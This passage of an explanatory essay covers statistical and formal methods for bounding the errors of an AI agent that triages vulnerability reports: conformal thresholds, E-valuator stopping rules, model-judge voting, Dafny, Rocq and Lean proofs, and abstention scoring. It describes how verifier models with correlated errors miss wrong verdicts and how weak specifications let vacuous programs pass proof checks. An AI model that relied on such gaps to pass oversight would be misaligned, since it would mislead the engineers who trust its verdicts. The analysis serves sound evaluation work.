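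The guarantee also requires the new cases to resemble the calibration cases. The exact condition, called exchangeability, is that every order of the calibration and new cases is equally likely. This condition fails if the mix of reports changes, or if the company calibrates on reports that were easy to label and then applies the threshold to all reports.

### Limiting false alarms during a run

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a verifier that scores an agent's work after every step. Stopping a run as soon as its score looks bad saves money, but each additional check is another chance to stop a good run by mistake. If each of 20 checks had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the verifier would stop 64% of the runs that would have succeeded.

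E-valuator combines the scores so far into one number,

M = (probability of these scores in a failing run) / (probability of these scores in a successful run),

and stops the run if M ever passes a threshold. If the two probabilities were known exactly, a threshold of 20 would keep false alarms to at most 5% (1/20), no matter how many steps the run took. In practice, a small program has to estimate M from labelled runs. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold from a second batch of labelled runs, using the highest M that each successful run reached.

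For this guarantee, the user chooses a limit on the false alarm rate, such as 5%, and an acceptable probability that an unlucky batch breaks that limit, perhaps also 5%. With those settings, the method never raises an alarm unless the second batch contains at least 59 successful runs. On six datasets and with three agents, the method kept to the limit better and caught more failing runs than using the verifier's scores directly. On one dataset, stopping early kept up to 90% of an agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

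The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed errors, so even a method that never stopped a run would meet it. If the flaw-checking agent would get 800 of 1,000 reports right, a 5% limit means the method stops at most about 40 of those 800 runs. It could let through 30 of the 200 wrong runs, or 170, depending on how good the verifier is.

For the company, a missed error is usually worse than a false alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues mention in a footnote that a user can swap the two roles to limit the share of failing runs that pass. The second batch would then need at least 59 failing runs, which means labelling about 295 reports if a fifth of runs fail. At a 5% limit, about 10 of the 200 wrong verdicts would pass, but there would be no limit on how many correct verdicts the method stopped. Like conformal prediction, both versions require new runs to resemble the labelled ones.

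### Whether repeated runs give a guarantee

Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, claim something stronger. They argue that repeating a prompt, and having a model judge the answers, can make the error rate on a task with a fixed input as low as one likes. If one run is right with probability p, the chance that N independent runs are all wrong is

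(1 − p)^N.

This formula is sound for a single question because runs with the same prompt and an empty context behave like independent draws, which the simulations by Zhang and colleagues support. But it gives only the probability that at least one run is right. On a misleading report, where the agent is right 12% of the time, 24 runs give a 95% chance that the right verdict appears at least once. Listing both "affected" and "not affected" would always include the right verdict. The difficulty is choosing between them, so the rest of the guarantee depends on the judge.

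More runs do not help with that choice. Rautenberg and Schippkus's formula for the chance that the chosen answer is wrong does not include N. The failure rate they give for the whole procedure does fall as N grows, but it is only the chance that the judge accepts no answer, so a judge that accepted every answer would have a failure rate of zero.

To reduce wrong choices, they take a majority vote over several calls to the judge. If each call accepts a wrong answer with probability f, and f is below one half, the chance that a vote of K calls accepts it is at most

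e^(−2K(½ − f)²).

This requires f to be below one half for the particular wrong answer, not just on average. Suppose the company's verifier accepts 30% of wrong verdicts on average, and the company takes a vote of 17 calls.

| How the 30% arises | Wrong verdicts accepted, one call | Wrong verdicts accepted, vote of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 200 has a 30% chance of passing | 60 | 8 |
| 60 always pass and 140 never do | 60 | 60 |

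The second row shows the earlier case of a verifier that shares the agent's misconception. If the verifier accepted a particular wrong verdict 60% of the time, voting would raise that to about 80%.

The experiments could not have revealed this problem, because their judge's errors were independent by design. The judge was a program, not a language model, and it flipped the correct label at random a quarter of the time. The small model Qwen3-4B had to find the sixth, seventh or eighth word of a sentence, and was right between 33% and 59% of the time. Rautenberg and Schippkus write that the results show their independence assumption is appropriate for simple tasks. The results support it for the model's answers to those three questions, but they provide no evidence about real judges. The guarantee is mathematically correct, but it assumes a judge with independent errors, which the company probably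 does not have.

### Tests and the limits of passing them

A test that runs a program can sometimes settle a single case. If an engineer sends the service a harmful input and it triggers the flaw, the service is affected, whatever the agent wrote. If the input doesn't trigger the flaw, the service may still be affected, because a different input might work.

Passing many tests is statistical evidence. If 3,000 inputs drawn at random from normal traffic cause no failure, then probably fewer than about 0.1% of such inputs would cause one. That may be good enough for ordinary use, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one that causes a failure.

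*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes this gap as the difference between correctness and completeness. Substituting a number into an equation can confirm that it is a solution, but cannot show that there are no others. Similarly, one working route to the vulnerable function is enough to support an "affected" verdict, but a "not affected" verdict often depends on there being no route at all. More samples do not close that gap, and Yin argues that only a formal system, in which a program can work through every case, can.

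Yin grades verification schemes by where the standard for a right answer comes from, and gives the lowest grade to any scheme in which a model supplies that standard, even if a different model checks the work. That seems too strict, since different models make partly different mistakes and a second one does catch some errors. Still, asking where the standard comes from is useful for any check. In one of Yin's examples, a verifier had been right in all 42 of its test cases, but the model it was checking gave it the wrong subproblems to verify.

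### Proof checkers and the choice of specification

A formal proof covers every input that a specification describes. A program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step fails to follow, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an unreliable model wrote it. However, the specification may not match what was intended, and the checker doesn't test for that.

Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 meets that specification, and the checker accepts the proof, although the right answer for the list 5, 3 and 7 is 7.

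They reran another group's system with Claude Opus 4.7 to measure how often something similar happens. The system writes short programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On the 164 problems of the HumanEval benchmark, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement about what the result should be, and only 1.9% linked the proof to a property defined in a separate specification. For most of the accepted programs, passing the check showed little more than that the program was well formed and would finish.

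The other group had not asked for such statements, so the mistake is to read 99.1% as the share of correct programs. The 1.9% is also a strict count, because it excludes useful statements written directly into the program. Vempaty and colleagues' own system required every proof to be linked to a defined property, but 11.5% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Many of the specifications probably did not capture the problem's requirements, although faulty tests or translation errors could account for some failures.

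### The proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs about real software used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

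The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a formal property that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and a proof checker called Rocq accepted them. Unlike fuzzing, which can try only some inputs, the proofs cover every input under the size limit.

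The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are the places where the tests call the libraries. A service that calls a library in another way may run code that no proof covers. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, a RISC-V processor, and a mathematical model of how Linux behaves. Many services run several threads on other processors. Claude also patched bugs it found, so a company should check whether a proof applies to the version it has installed.

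A proof that a program will not crash does not rule out logic bugs, such as accepting an expired password. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behaviour that breaks the unwritten rules of how software should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures automated tools look for.

A richer specification can rule out more errors. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), agents at Google DeepMind proved that the code of the messaging app Signal has several security properties, including that each side can confirm who the other is. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which the proof checker Lean verified. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor that people have to trust, equal to 0.4% of the proof's length. A mistake in them could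 make the proof irrelevant without causing Lean to reject it.

A proof could settle a narrow question for the flaw-checking agent, such as whether any input under 64 MB can crash one part of the service. Nobody has a formal specification for "this flaw matters to our service", so confidence in most verdicts will depend on measured error rates.

### Whether some error is unavoidable

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model will make errors after its first stage of training, even if its training text contains none. They do this by linking writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and someone sorts them by calling a statement true if the model gives it a high enough probability. The share of the model's own statements that are wrong is then at least

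2 × (share sorted wrongly) − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ.

The second term is small for facts such as birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers each. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in its training text, and the first stage of training tends to make it small. When both terms are small, if the sorting gets 10% of the statements wrong, at least about 20% of what the model writes will be wrong.

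The result still allows for systems that never make errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it is never wrong. The bound does not rule this program out because its probabilities do not match ordinary text, which makes δ large. They conclude that such errors are inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond the first stage.

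The definition of an error also matters. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, a fact is anything the source of the training documents can contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true, and a correct verdict on the company's private code could count as a hallucination. The theory therefore gives no minimum error rate for the flaw-checking agent, which can also open the notice instead of relying on memory.

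A different limit comes from the theory of computation, which shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether a given function will ever run. But a checker can avoid ever being wrong by answering "unknown" in some cases.

Abstaining is thus a good reply to the claim that error is unavoidable, but an agent that always abstains is useless. To be useful, an agent has to recognise the cases it would get wrong, which is hard when it has a misconception, because its wrong verdicts then look as certain as its right ones.

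Scoring can at least stop rewarding guesses. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a level t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At a t of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points.

| | Right | Wrong | No verdict | Ordinary score | Score with t at 90% |
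|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 800 | 200 | 0 | 800 | −1,000 |
| Agent with verifier | 720 | 60 | 220 | 720 | 180 |

The agent alone gets the higher ordinary score, but the version that sometimes withholds a verdict scores higher when the penalty is applied. The company should choose t by comparing the harm an error does with the cost of asking a person.

### A statement of remaining risk

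With the figures from its sample of 200, the company could give its engineers this statement:

> Between 1 September and 30 November, the agent received 1,000 reports. It gave a verdict on 780 and passed the other 220 to our staff, whose error rate on those reports we have not measured. We drew 200 of the 780 verdicts at random, and people who had not seen them worked out the right answers. Fifteen verdicts were wrong (7.5%, with a 95% interval of 4.6% to 12.0%). Of the 140 "not affected" verdicts in the sample, five were wrong (3.6%, interval 1.5% to 8.1%). The agent gave about 550 such verdicts, so it probably missed about 20 flaws that do affect us, and may have missed as many as 45. We do not know which ones. In four of the five cases, our service called the vulnerable function through another library. If a report involves a function that we might reach that way, someone should check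 it before it is closed. An ordinary program compares the version numbers, so that step is correct if the program has no bugs and both the notice and our list of installed versions are accurate. We have no proof that any verdict as a whole is right. These figures apply to the model, prompt and sources we were using on 30 November. We will measure again if any of them changes, or if the reports start to look different.
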